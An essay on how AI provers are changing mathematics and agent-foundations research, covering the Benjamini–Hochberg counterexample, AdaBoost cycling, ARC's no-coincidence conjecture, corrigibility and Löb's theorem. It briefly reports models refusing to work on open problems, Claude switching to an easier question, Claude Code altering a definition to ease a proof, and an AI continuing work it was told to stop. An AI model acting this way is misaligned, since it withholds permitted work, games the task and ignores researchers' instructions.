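A biologist who tests thousands of genes for a link to a disease will get some false alarms. The standard way to limit them is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995). Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the gene has no effect. With $m$ tests and a target level $\alpha$, the procedure finds the largest $r$ such that at least $r$ of the p-values are no larger than $\alpha r/m$, and reports those tests as discoveries. Suppose $\alpha = 0.05$ and the five p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.035, 0.2 and 0.6. Two p-values are below 0.02, the threshold for $r = 2$. The thresholds for $r = 3$, $4$ and $5$ are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, but only two, three and three p-values fall below them, so the procedure reports two discoveries.

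If $R$ is the number of discoveries and $V$ the number of false ones, the false discovery rate is

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that this is at most $\alpha$ when the tests are independent. But measurements on neighbouring genes are often correlated. Researchers also usually use two-sided tests, because they don't know in advance whether an effect will be positive or negative. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the guarantee still held for two-sided tests on normally distributed measurements with any correlations, and extensive simulations supported this belief.

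Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, showed that it does not. In his counterexample, all the measurements depend on one shared random number $Z$, drawn from the standard normal distribution:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no effect (96\%):}\quad & X = 0.3Z + \text{noise}\\
\text{weaker effect (1\%):}\quad & X = 2.4 - 0.3Z + \text{noise}\\
\text{stronger effect (3\%):}\quad & X = 4.4 - 0.72Z + \text{noise}
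\end{aligned}
$$

Each measurement has independent noise, scaled so that every $X$ has variance 1. When $Z$ is far from zero, all the measurements without an effect shift together and many more of them look extreme. If $Z$ is very negative, the measurements with real effects also move further from zero, so the procedure makes more discoveries and loosens its cut-off just when false alarms are most common. If $Z$ is very positive, the measurements with real effects move closer to zero, and false alarms make up more of the list of discoveries.

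Dobriban lists how much each range of $Z$ contributes to the total. Dividing each contribution by the probability of its range gives a false share of about 0.6% for $Z$ between −1 and 1, well under his target of 1%, but about 6% between 2 and 3, and 39% between 3 and 4. These higher values of $Z$ are rare, but they raise the average to more than 1.04%.

#### Why it is easy to check

A proof of the conjecture would have to cover every number of tests and every pattern of correlation. The counterexample only needs one inequality for one model. Suppose that the procedure's cut-off is $\tau$, meaning that it reports every p-value up to $\tau$. By the rule above, it makes $R = m\tau/\alpha$ discoveries. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of the no-effect tests with p-values up to $\tau$, the number of false discoveries is $0.96\,m\,F(\tau)$. The false share is therefore

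$$\frac{V}{R} = \frac{0.96\,\alpha\,F(\tau)}{\tau}.$$

Once we fix $Z$, the remaining noise is independent, so with enough tests $F$ comes very close to a known curve. The cut-off has no simple formula, but we only need to bound it between two numbers $v$ and $w$. The false share is then at least $0.96\,\alpha\,F(v)/w$.

A computer program does this for a thousand narrow ranges of $Z$ between −5 and 5 and adds up the results. It uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a small range certain to contain the exact value, so rounding errors cannot produce a false result. The total is at least 0.010416, above the target of 0.01. A sceptical reader has to check two short lemmas, some facts about the normal distribution and a Python program a few pages long.

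Anyone can also simulate the model. With 20,000 tests, Dobriban estimated the rate at 0.01036, with a 95% interval from 0.01016 to 0.01056. With 5,000 or 10,000 tests, the interval included 0.01, which helps explain why earlier simulations had not revealed the problem.

GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the counterexample, the proof and the code in about 90 minutes. Dobriban gave it the definition of the procedure and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture, without telling it which answer experts expected. He then checked everything and edited a draft the model had written. GPT-5.5 had failed after roughly 20 hours with several agents, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*. That article quotes Dobriban giving the excess as 0.104 against 0.1, but the theorem in his preprint concerns 0.0104 against 0.01, which is the same relative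 excess.

The violation is larger than the first example suggested. In *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, Lei (2026) proved that the procedure's FDR can exceed its target at every level. For a target of 0.1, the worst-case FDR is at least 0.121. The ratio of the worst case to the target grows without limit as the target shrinks, so no constant correction factor can repair the guarantee. Lei conjectures exactly how fast the ratio grows, and neither he nor GPT-5.6 Sol could disprove the conjecture.

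### AdaBoost and the cost of checking

At COLT in 2012, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies asked about AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. In each round, AdaBoost chooses the classifier that does best on the weighted training examples, then gives more weight to the examples that this classifier gets wrong. If $D_t(i)$ is the weight of example $i$ in round $t$, the update is

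$$D_{t+1}(i) = \frac{D_t(i)}{1 + r_t M_{ij}},$$

where $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the chosen classifier $j$ is right about example $i$ and −1 if it is wrong, and $r_t$ measures how well the classifier did. In small cases the weights end up repeating a finite cycle. Do they always?

Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, showed that AdaBoost does not always settle into a finite cycle. The counterexample is a set of 2,500 examples that combines two small learning problems. Both approach the same cycle, but at different rates, and AdaBoost always works on whichever is currently further behind. The logarithms of the two rates have an irrational ratio, so in the long run each problem gets an irrational fraction of the updates. In a finite cycle that fraction would have to be rational.

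This took about two weeks and more than a hundred queries. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted proofs while Claude Opus 4.6 summarised the attempts and suggested directions. The models often refused to work on the problem because they identified it as open. After several proofs failed, people told GPT-5.4 Pro to pursue a disproof, and it found the construction.

Although the result was a counterexample, checking it took over a month, longer than finding it. A program can verify the finite calculations in exact fractions, but someone still has to follow the argument from those calculations to the behaviour after infinitely many rounds. Dobriban's argument for that step is much shorter. Later, conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reduced the counterexample from $10^{30}$ training examples to 2,500 and simplified the proof, so newer models can also make an existing result easier to check.

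### Proofs from sketches

Most theorists spend more time on their own questions than on famous open ones. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who study machine learning theory, describe this kind of work in *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* (Amazon Science, March 2026). The previous summer, they had taken three weeks to write a 50-page paper that would normally have taken months. The paper is about a network of learners that share a dataset but each see only some of its features.

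Kearns and Roth already knew roughly how the proofs should go. In a typical prompt, they claimed that some learner in a long enough chain should quickly approach the best possible linear model. They added that the proof should use the fact that the error never rises along the chain. The AI turned this into definitions, a theorem and a proof that were imperfect but good enough to correct. It also came up with a simple lemma they had not known, which shortened one of the main arguments. They say AI has contributed key ideas to more recent papers.

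Kearns and Roth estimate that the AI's proofs were right perhaps three-quarters of the time. Ryu's figure was closer to one in five, with tools from the same year. Both numbers are rough, but it makes sense that Kearns and Roth's is higher, because they supplied the outline of a proof and Ryu had none to give. A 25% error rate is still high for a long paper. If ten lemmas each had an independent 75% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 6% of the time. Kearns and Roth could often repair the errors they spotted, but building on an unnoticed error usually led to a dead end. The AI also kept returning to a finished subproject after they had told it to stop, and could lose hours on trivial tasks such as printing a loop counter.

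Their main worry about training is that students learn to judge proofs by struggling to write them, and AI now does the writing. They suggest that junior researchers write some papers without AI and learn to use the tools separately. They also argue that the main purpose of peer review is to direct researchers' limited attention to the best work, which is much harder now that wrong or dull papers can look polished. Automatic checks for errors would help with the wrong papers and leave reviewers free to judge whether a result is interesting, but they wouldn't identify the dull ones.

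### Regret bounds

By the autumn of 2026, researchers were using AI in much the same way on regret bounds, which alignment theorists also study. For *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026), the researchers spent July and August working out a bound with GPT-5.6 Sol. On 6 September GPT-6 Astra proposed a change to a different algorithm, and they built the final paper on that instead. The next day, another group asked Astra about a related setting and got a four-page note containing the key idea of *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (2026). Their final proof differs substantially from the note.

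The models' first versions often need a lot of work. In *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026), one step of the model's proof needed exponentially many calls to a subroutine, worked for only one way of measuring error and relied on an obscure function. The model fixed the first problem when prompted, and the researchers fixed the other two, partly by noticing a connection to online learning that made the proof much shorter.

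A loosely worded question can also lead a model to an easier theorem. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) studies an algorithm that solves $n$ linear equations by repeatedly picking one at random. The researchers asked Gemini whether a certain bound held with a constant independent of the equations and the number of steps, but forgot to say that the constant also had to be independent of $n$. In some conversations Gemini let it depend on $n$, which makes the problem considerably simpler.

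Most of these researchers checked the proofs themselves. For *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also wrote a Lean version, and separate instances of Astra checked whether it matched the paper. Copies of one model may well miss the same mismatch, so this is weaker evidence than a careful human reading. In information theory, a human–AI team checked its whole proof with Lean's kernel for *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026). People first reduced the conjecture to an optimisation problem in 14 variables, and the AI then led the work of dividing the space into regions and bounding each one.

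### How much carries over to alignment theory

Alignment theorists ask similar questions about convergence, regret and guarantees that should hold in every environment. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites both AI safety work and standard results on regret. The paper grew out of a few months of brainstorming with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

The assumptions are often very different, though. Jang and Ryu's theorem requires a convex function, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. Sellke and Yin assume that the true distribution is one of those the learner considers. Without that assumption, learners can get worse with more data, even in simple examples. The assumption usually fails for an agent in a world far more complicated than any of its models, and agent foundations is largely about such agents.

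The solved problems also had agreed definitions, which many questions in alignment theory still lack. *Relatively Smart II* (2026) is a more realistic guide to work on such questions. The researchers introduced a new notion of learning with unlabelled data, chose the questions and proved the first positive result without AI. They also decided what should count as a tractable learner. GPT-5.6 then helped them construct an example showing that tractable learning is impossible in their model, and they corrected substantive flaws in several of its suggestions.

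Dobriban's approach may be the easiest to copy. A theorist with a precise conjecture about all environments can ask a model to prove or disprove it before spending months on a proof. If the model finds a counterexample that reduces to a short calculation, the theorist can check it quickly and see which assumption the conjecture was missing.

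## Deciding whether an agent-foundations question is ready for a prover

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates back to 1884. The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length using polynomial formulas. If a certain determinant, built from the map's partial derivatives, is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse near every point. According to the conjecture, it then also has a single polynomial inverse that works everywhere. The counterexample, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* prints, sends $(x, y, z)$ to the three numbers

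$$
\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.
\end{aligned}
$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) both go to (0, 2, 0), so the map has no inverse. Checking this takes about a page of algebra. Mathematicians had finished the check by the time Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

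It was clear exactly what Alpöge had refuted. In agent foundations it often would not be, so it is worth testing a question before spending money on a prover. The test is whether two researchers who know the field would independently write the question as the same theorem statement, and whether both would accept a proof or refutation of that statement as an answer.

The two statements can be worded differently as long as each implies the other, and a prover can often settle whether they do, too.

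A question can pass this test and still be far too hard. For example, Scientific American reports that when a team at Anthropic asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, Claude soon gave up and turned to a similar-sounding question. Anyone can see such a switch when the original question is stated exactly, but a researcher may miss it when the statement is loose.

The test sorts questions in agent foundations into four kinds:

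| Kind of question | Same statement? | Would a proof settle it? | What a prover can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a proof on paper | Yes | Yes | Mechanise the proof or expose a gap |
| A precise open conjecture | Yes, or nearly | Usually | Look for a proof or a counterexample |
| A concept without an agreed definition | No | No | Derive what each candidate definition implies |
| A choice between principles | Yes, one for each principle | No | Confirm what each principle recommends |

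### Theorems with a proof on paper

Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what they know. Such a reasoner must be as sure of any true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead defines a reasoner with limited time. Every day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for each sentence of a formal language, which is the probability it gives that the sentence is true. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited loss.

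Suppose that an efficient program lists theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, and that on day $n$ the reasoner keeps pricing $\phi_n$ at 90 cents or less. A trader can buy one share, wait until the slow process proves the sentence, and then buy a share in the latest theorem on the list. The trader never risks more than a dollar and gains at least ten cents on each share, so its profits grow without bound. The definition of a logical inductor rules this out, and the same argument works for any fixed gap below a dollar. A logical inductor's price for $\phi_n$ on day $n$ must therefore approach one dollar, even if the slow process takes far longer than $n$ days to prove $\phi_n$.

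Two researchers would write this theorem the same way because the paper defines prices, traders and profits exactly. The proofs fill about fifty pages of appendices, so they are slow for a person to check and well suited to a prover. Results about modal agents, idealised programs that act on what they can prove about each other, are ready for a prover in the same sense.

Mechanising such theorems would not make them more practical. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as abysmal and its convergence bounds as uncomputable, so in general nobody can calculate the day by which its prices will be close to the truth.

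### A conjecture about coincidences

The Alignment Research Center looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. It relies on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that when a mathematical fact looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is always a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, there ought to be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. In 2023 the centre turned this idea into a conjecture about circuits, which it set out in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

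Take a circuit $C$ that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits and is reversible, meaning that each of its gates has an inverse. Call the circuit surprising if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

- for every surprising circuit, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the size of the circuit, that makes $V$ accept;
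- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

To see why such a circuit is surprising, treat $C$ as a random shuffle of its possible inputs. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 5$ there are 1,024 such inputs, each with a 1 in 32 chance of a hit, so the expected number of hits is 32. The chance of no hits at all is roughly one in a hundred trillion. But a circuit that flips every bit has no hits, because zeros at the end become ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with no hits has some structure that short advice can describe.

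If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would imply that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short proof of its unsatisfiability. Most complexity theorists believe this is false, as do the researchers at the centre. The remaining 1% lets $V$ accept some circuits that only look structured.

In a footnote, the Alignment Research Center shows why it is hard to tell surprising circuits from other circuits. Given any circuit $D$, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves $(x, y, z)$ unchanged when $D(x) = 1$ and flips every bit of $z$ when $D(x) = 0$. If $D(x) = 1$ for some $x$, setting $z$ to all zeros gives an output that also ends in zeros, so the new circuit is surprising exactly when no such $x$ exists. The footnote states this condition backwards. The error doesn't affect the argument, but a proof assistant would have rejected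 it.

#### How well it passes the test

Readers have already stated the conjecture in different ways. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which derives a stronger version under an extra assumption, applies the 99% only to random circuits that are not surprising. In the comments under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a researcher replied that the two versions are equivalent as long as surprising circuits are extremely rare, which seems very likely but has not been proved.

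Another commenter found a more serious problem with the choice of gates. A common reversible gate, the Toffoli gate, flips one bit if two other bits are both 1. A circuit containing only Toffoli gates maps an input of all zeros to all zeros, so it is never surprising. For such circuits the conjecture is vacuously true, because none of them satisfies its assumptions and $V$ can reject everything. The centre's footnotes avoid the problem by drawing each gate at random from all 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. But somebody writing the conjecture in Lean could easily take "reversible circuit" to mean a circuit of Toffoli gates, and get a quick but worthless proof.

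The second half of the test is harder to pass. If the conjecture is true, the Alignment Research Center expects it to be independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that is surprising by chance. In that case no prover could prove it. If somebody found a proof, perhaps with a $V$ that only tests a clever sample of inputs, the centre would probably want to revise the conjecture. It considers an uninteresting proof more likely than an uninteresting refutation.

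A refutation would matter more, because it might make the centre lose faith that neural networks have the kind of explanation it is looking for and change its research direction. It would need an infinite family of surprising circuits without short advice, not a simple list of counterexamples. But as a commenter pointed out, a proof that every circuit in the family is surprising could itself serve as the advice. A model would therefore have to show indirectly that every $V$ fails somewhere. There seems to be no published AI attempt on the conjecture. A prover could still usefully start by searching for a $V$ that makes the conjecture trivial, because a success would be easy to check and would show the centre what to change.

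### A question about regret

Vanessa Kosoy works on a learning-theoretic approach to alignment, in which researchers try to prove that an agent will do well in every environment it might face. Existing guarantees often apply to agents that nobody could build. AISI cites her work and asks whether there is a simplicity-based prior for which both the best plan and its Bayesian regret can be computed in polynomial time.

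Bayesian regret is an average over the environments that the agent considers possible:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi) = \sum_\mu \zeta(\mu)\,\big(V^*_\mu - V^\pi_\mu\big).$$

Here $\zeta(\mu)$ is the prior probability of environment $\mu$, $V^\pi_\mu$ is the expected reward of the agent's plan $\pi$ in that environment, and $V^*_\mu$ is the expected reward of the best plan for someone who knows the environment. For example, suppose you have ten presses to divide between two buttons. One button pays a dollar per press and the other never pays, and you think there is a 75% chance that the left one pays. The best plan is to press the left button first and switch if it doesn't pay. This loses nothing if the left button pays and one dollar if the right one does, so the Bayesian regret is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 dollars.

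This example also shows a gap in the question. If the agent considers only these two environments, anyone can easily work out the best plan and its regret, and we can give the simpler environment the higher prior. This meets all the stated requirements, yet nobody at AISI would accept it as an answer. If the agent instead considers every environment that a computer program could generate, nobody can compute the best plan. AISI wants a language for describing environments that lies between these extremes. Two researchers would probably disagree about how much the language has to express, so the question is not quite ready for a prover.

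AISI's question becomes ready for a prover once somebody picks a language. AISI suggests two of Kosoy's candidates, string machines and compositional polytope MDPs. For either one, a prover could try to find a polynomial-time planning algorithm or show that planning is computationally hard. The agent-foundations index on GreaterWrong lists a 2024 post titled "Time complexity for deterministic string machines", so people have already worked on questions of this narrower form. A proof that planning is hard for string machines would rule out only string machines, leaving AISI's broader question open.

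### Concepts without an agreed definition

In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Alex Altair asks how to tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an agent. An answer would be very useful for safety evaluations, but the question isn't yet mathematical. One researcher might define an agent by how well it achieves goals in different environments, another by whether it contains a model of the world. A theorem about the first definition would be of little use to someone who prefers the second.

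#### Corrigibility

Roughly, a corrigible AI system lets people correct it, change its goals or switch it off. A commenter on Altair's 2025 essay on GreaterWrong remarked that an empty Python terminal is already corrigible in a sense, since it does whatever you tell it to in Python. Most people feel that the terminal is missing something, but the commenter found it hard to say what. A definition that counts the terminal as corrigible could still be right if another condition captures usefulness. Until people agree on whether the definition should include the terminal, there is no definite statement for a prover to prove.

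#### Logical counterfactuals

Suppose that an agent is a computer program choosing between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. To choose well, it considers what would happen if it took each of them. But the program is deterministic, so one of these suppositions contradicts a mathematical fact about its own code. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if such a fact were different. Ordinary logic gives the wrong kind of answer:

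```lean
theorem worthless (action payoff : Nat) (h : action = 5) :
    action = 10 → payoff = 0 := by
  intro h'
  omega

theorem priceless (action payoff : Nat) (h : action = 5) :
    action = 10 → payoff = 1000000 := by
  intro h'
  omega
```

If the program takes the five dollars, Lean can prove both that taking the ten gives nothing and that it gives a million dollars. An "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it, so the tactic `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, only has to show that the action cannot be both 5 and 10. Both theorems are correct, but neither establishes what the agent would get by taking the ten. An agent that relied on the first might take the five because it wrongly concluded that the ten was worthless.

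Theorists therefore need a different notion of "if", but they disagree about what should stay the same when we imagine the program choosing otherwise. A stronger prover would not help, because it would only find more proofs that use the wrong notion.

#### Mechanistic estimates

Researchers sometimes agree on clear cases of a concept but lack a definition of it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how a neural network behaves by studying its internals instead of extrapolating from samples. It calls such estimates "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC has no clear definition of the word. The usual explanation is that you should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles what you have observed.

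Each whole number from 1 to $2^{30}$ (about a billion) can be given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose that, to estimate the average value, you check 1,000 numbers and get +1 for 480 of them and −1 for 520, a total of −40. Ordinary sampling puts the average at −40/1,000 = −0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from zero, because there is no apparent reason for either sign to be more common, and corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives $-40/2^{30}$, or about −0.00000004. The centre accepts the mechanistic method and rejects ordinary sampling.

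This example is precise enough for a prover, but the general idea is not. The Alignment Research Center has long hoped to detect when a model has done well "for the wrong reasons", which would help to catch deception, but it says nobody has yet turned that into a well-defined conjecture.

### Choices that no theorem settles

Newcomb's problem has precise definitions on both sides. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, evidential reasoning values the closed box alone at 990,000 dollars and both boxes at 11,000, while causal reasoning always puts both boxes 1,000 dollars ahead. Lean accepts both calculations:

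```lean
theorem evidential : 99 * 1000000 > 1 * 1000000 + 100 * 1000 := by omega

theorem causal (q : Nat) : q * 1000000 + 100 * 1000 > q * 1000000 := by omega
```

The amounts are in cents so that all the numbers are whole. In the first theorem, 99 is the percentage chance of finding the million if you take one box, and 1 is the percentage chance if you take two. In the second, `q` is the percentage chance that the million is already in the box, and it is the same on both sides because your choice cannot change it.

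The theorems don't contradict each other, since they compare different quantities. A general version shows how far apart the two theories are. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, evidential reasoning favours the closed box alone when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p > 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000,$$

that is, when $p$ is above 0.5005. A predictor who is only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. Causal reasoning still recommends both boxes when the predictor is right every time.

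Supporters of one box point out that people who choose it usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually don't. Supporters of two boxes reply that a friend who could see inside the closed box would always advise you to take both. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which probability should guide a choice, and a calculation that already uses one of those probabilities can't settle that. Theorists have derived both theories from axioms about rational preference, but people then disagree about the axioms.

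This question therefore passes the first half of the readiness test, once for each theory, but fails the second. A prover can still show what the theories recommend in less familiar problems, and somebody may change their mind after seeing a recommendation they cannot accept. New formal versions also keep appearing. The GreaterWrong index lists December 2025 proofs for a formalisation of Newcomb-like problems in infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent works with a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. A prover could check those proofs, but the reader would still have to decide whether preparing for the worst is the right principle.

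### Are definitions the bottleneck?

Many of the most important questions in agent foundations are still of the third kind. In "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science" (GreaterWrong), Altair writes that researchers are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". He adds in the comments that after more than three years he doesn't yet have a theory that makes strong claims, and that even more work is discarded before it becomes a theorem than after. If this is typical, most projects never reach the stage that AI provers speed up.

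A mathematician who wants to mechanise alignment theory agrees, admitting in a proposal on the fundraising site Manifund that the field is currently held back more by a lack of good definitions and conjectures than by a lack of proofs. This admission deserves some weight because someone asking for a grant to write Lean has an incentive to claim the opposite. The applicant adds that we don't have a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system.

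Researchers who use language models every day report something similar. In the 2026 discussion *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one of them says that models are good at finding known facts and occasionally complete a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple, and that they are "almost always useless" for anything novel. This is one small group's experience, and when someone asked about newer models, including Fable, the reply was that it was too early to tell.

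#### Testing definitions by their consequences

Finding a definition often involves a lot of proving. Researchers write down a candidate, work out what follows from it, and discard it if the results are absurd or trivial. With a prover that produced proofs quickly, they could test dozens of candidates instead of two or three.

Before stating the no-coincidence conjecture for circuits, researchers at the centre tried the idea on triangle counts in random graphs. Each graph has three groups of $n$ points, and each possible line between points in different groups is present with a probability of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 points in each group, the expected number of triangles is about a million, give or take a few thousand. Far more than that would be an outrageous coincidence. The researchers proved that a fast algorithm with short advice can always recognise such a coincidence, so the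 principle holds in this setting. But the reason was dull, and two other researchers, Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt, extended the result to polygons and to the permanent of a matrix. The centre concluded that these settings were too simple.

The next two versions, both about circuits, failed. In the first, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. An algorithm could recognise this without advice by trying a few random inputs, and many natural random circuits give the same output on every input anyway. The second version, about circuits that never output all zeros, removed the shortcut but not the problem with random circuits. As far as the centre knows, reversible circuits solved both problems.

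Logical induction has a similar history. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory theory of uncertainty about mathematics, so researchers collected properties that a good reasoner should have. One was that a computer should be able to approximate the reasoner's beliefs. This ruled out a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, because Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable method approximates it. The trading definition won support because many of the desired properties follow from it.

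The Alignment Research Center's more recent work suggests that proofs can even make a vague idea clearer. *Competing with sampling* describes the center's current guiding principle as a "semi-formalization". The principle is that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. "Mechanistic" still has no definition, but researchers have found an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of neural network. The center reports that they learn something important each time they extend the approach to a new type, and that technical progress has made the overall picture clearer.

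#### What the evidence supports

In all these cases people chose the candidates, knew what to test them for and recognised when a result was dull. Logical induction could draw on properties that philosophers and logicians had discussed since at least 1950. Most concepts in agent foundations have no comparable list of properties to test. AI provers may also change the candidate being tested. The Manifund applicant has seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and the resulting proof then doesn't test the original candidate.

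The possible gain depends on how researchers spend their time. If proofs take up 20% of a ten-month project, a prover that did all of them would save two months. If most of the time spent "on definitions" goes into working out what draft definitions imply, the saving could be much larger. Altair says he spends his time reading mathematics, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. This includes both work a prover could do and work it couldn't, but nobody seems to have measured how much time each takes.

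Proving a definition's consequences also cannot show that it fits real agents. Critics of Altair's essay argued that a theory of agency should be tested on people and current AI models, and that theorists who never do this could keep proving correct but irrelevant theorems forever. Altair replied that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality and will test a theory once he has one. He compares the field to the early theory of computation, which made rapid progress after Alan Turing defined what a computer is. One critic answered that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition.

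Another commenter questioned the history behind the comparison. Turing introduced his machines in 1936 to answer a precise question from David Hilbert, who had asked for a mechanical method of deciding whether any given mathematical statement is provable. To show that no such method exists, Turing had to define exactly what a mechanical method is. This suggests that a precise question can lead to a good definition, though Turing also had a clear idea of what the definition had to cover, namely everything a person could calculate by following rules.

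Before anyone proposes a definition of a concept such as corrigibility, researchers could describe ten or twenty simple systems, including the Python terminal, and agree on which are corrigible. A prover could then check each new definition against the whole list in an afternoon. If the researchers cannot agree even on the terminal, they can discuss that case first.

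## Checking the libraries for provability logic and computability

Once a question is precise, the next step is to find out which of its concepts a proof assistant's library already contains. An AI prover has to build whatever is missing, which takes time and adds definitions that may be wrong. A library definition is safer because other people have usually proved enough about it to expose a mistake.

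Modal agents act on proofs about each other, so to state a result about them from scratch, you have to encode formulas and proofs as numbers, write an arithmetical formula for "x encodes a proof of y", and show that it behaves as provability should. A Lean library now contains all of this, but the groundwork for results about efficient computation is less complete.

### The logic of provability

Let T be a theory of the whole numbers, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), and write □A for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "T proves A". The standard way of writing □A satisfies three derivability conditions:

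- **D1:** if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **D2:** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3:** T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because T can verify any particular proof step by step. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B. D3 is roughly D1 proved inside T.

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. This is surprising because □A → A only expresses that A is true if T proves it. An AI system that justified its trust in its own proof system by proving □A → A for every A would therefore prove every sentence, which is the obstacle in the tiling problem.

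The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence B, for which T proves

$$B \leftrightarrow (\Box B \to A).$$

Gödel's diagonal construction provides such a sentence. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By D1 and D2, T proves □B → □(□B → A).
2. By D2 again, T proves □B → (□□B → □A).
3. D3 gives □B → □□B, so T proves □B → □A.
4. We assumed that T proves □A → A, so T proves □B → A.
5. This is the right-hand side of the definition of B, so T proves B.
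6. By D1, T proves □B, and step 4 then gives A.

If A is a contradiction, written ⊥, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ expresses that T is consistent, and T can prove it only if T proves ⊥.

Gödel–Löb logic, or GL, captures this kind of reasoning without any arithmetic. Its formulas are built from letters such as p and q, the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are the tautologies of ordinary logic, D2, and □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem written as a formula. One rule infers B from A and A → B, and another infers □A from A. D3 follows from these axioms and rules.

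The fixpoint theorem for GL removes self-reference. Suppose that every p in a formula A(p) stands inside a □. Then some formula D, which contains no p and only letters that occur in A, satisfies

$$\mathrm{GL} \vdash D \leftrightarrow A(D),$$

and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. For example, Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, p ↔ ¬□p. The solution is D = ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of T. The theorem matters for agents because their definitions refer to each other in a circle, and it guarantees that the circle has exactly one solution.

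By Solovay's completeness theorem, GL proves a modal formula exactly when PA proves every realization of it. A realization, as Sevilla Molina calls it in *Solovay's theorems of arithmetical adequacy for GL*, translates the formula into arithmetic by replacing each letter with any arithmetical sentence and □ with the provability predicate. An algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula, although none can decide in general what PA proves. A finite calculation can therefore answer a question about modal agents that seems to involve all possible proofs in arithmetic.

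### Two FairBots

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the open-source version, the players submit programs that can read each other's code. One possible program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls this program IsMeBot and notes that it is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect.

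FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Let two FairBots play, perhaps written by different people in different styles. Write p for "the first cooperates" and q for "the second cooperates". By the definition of FairBot, T proves

$$p \leftrightarrow \Box q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q \leftrightarrow \Box p.$$

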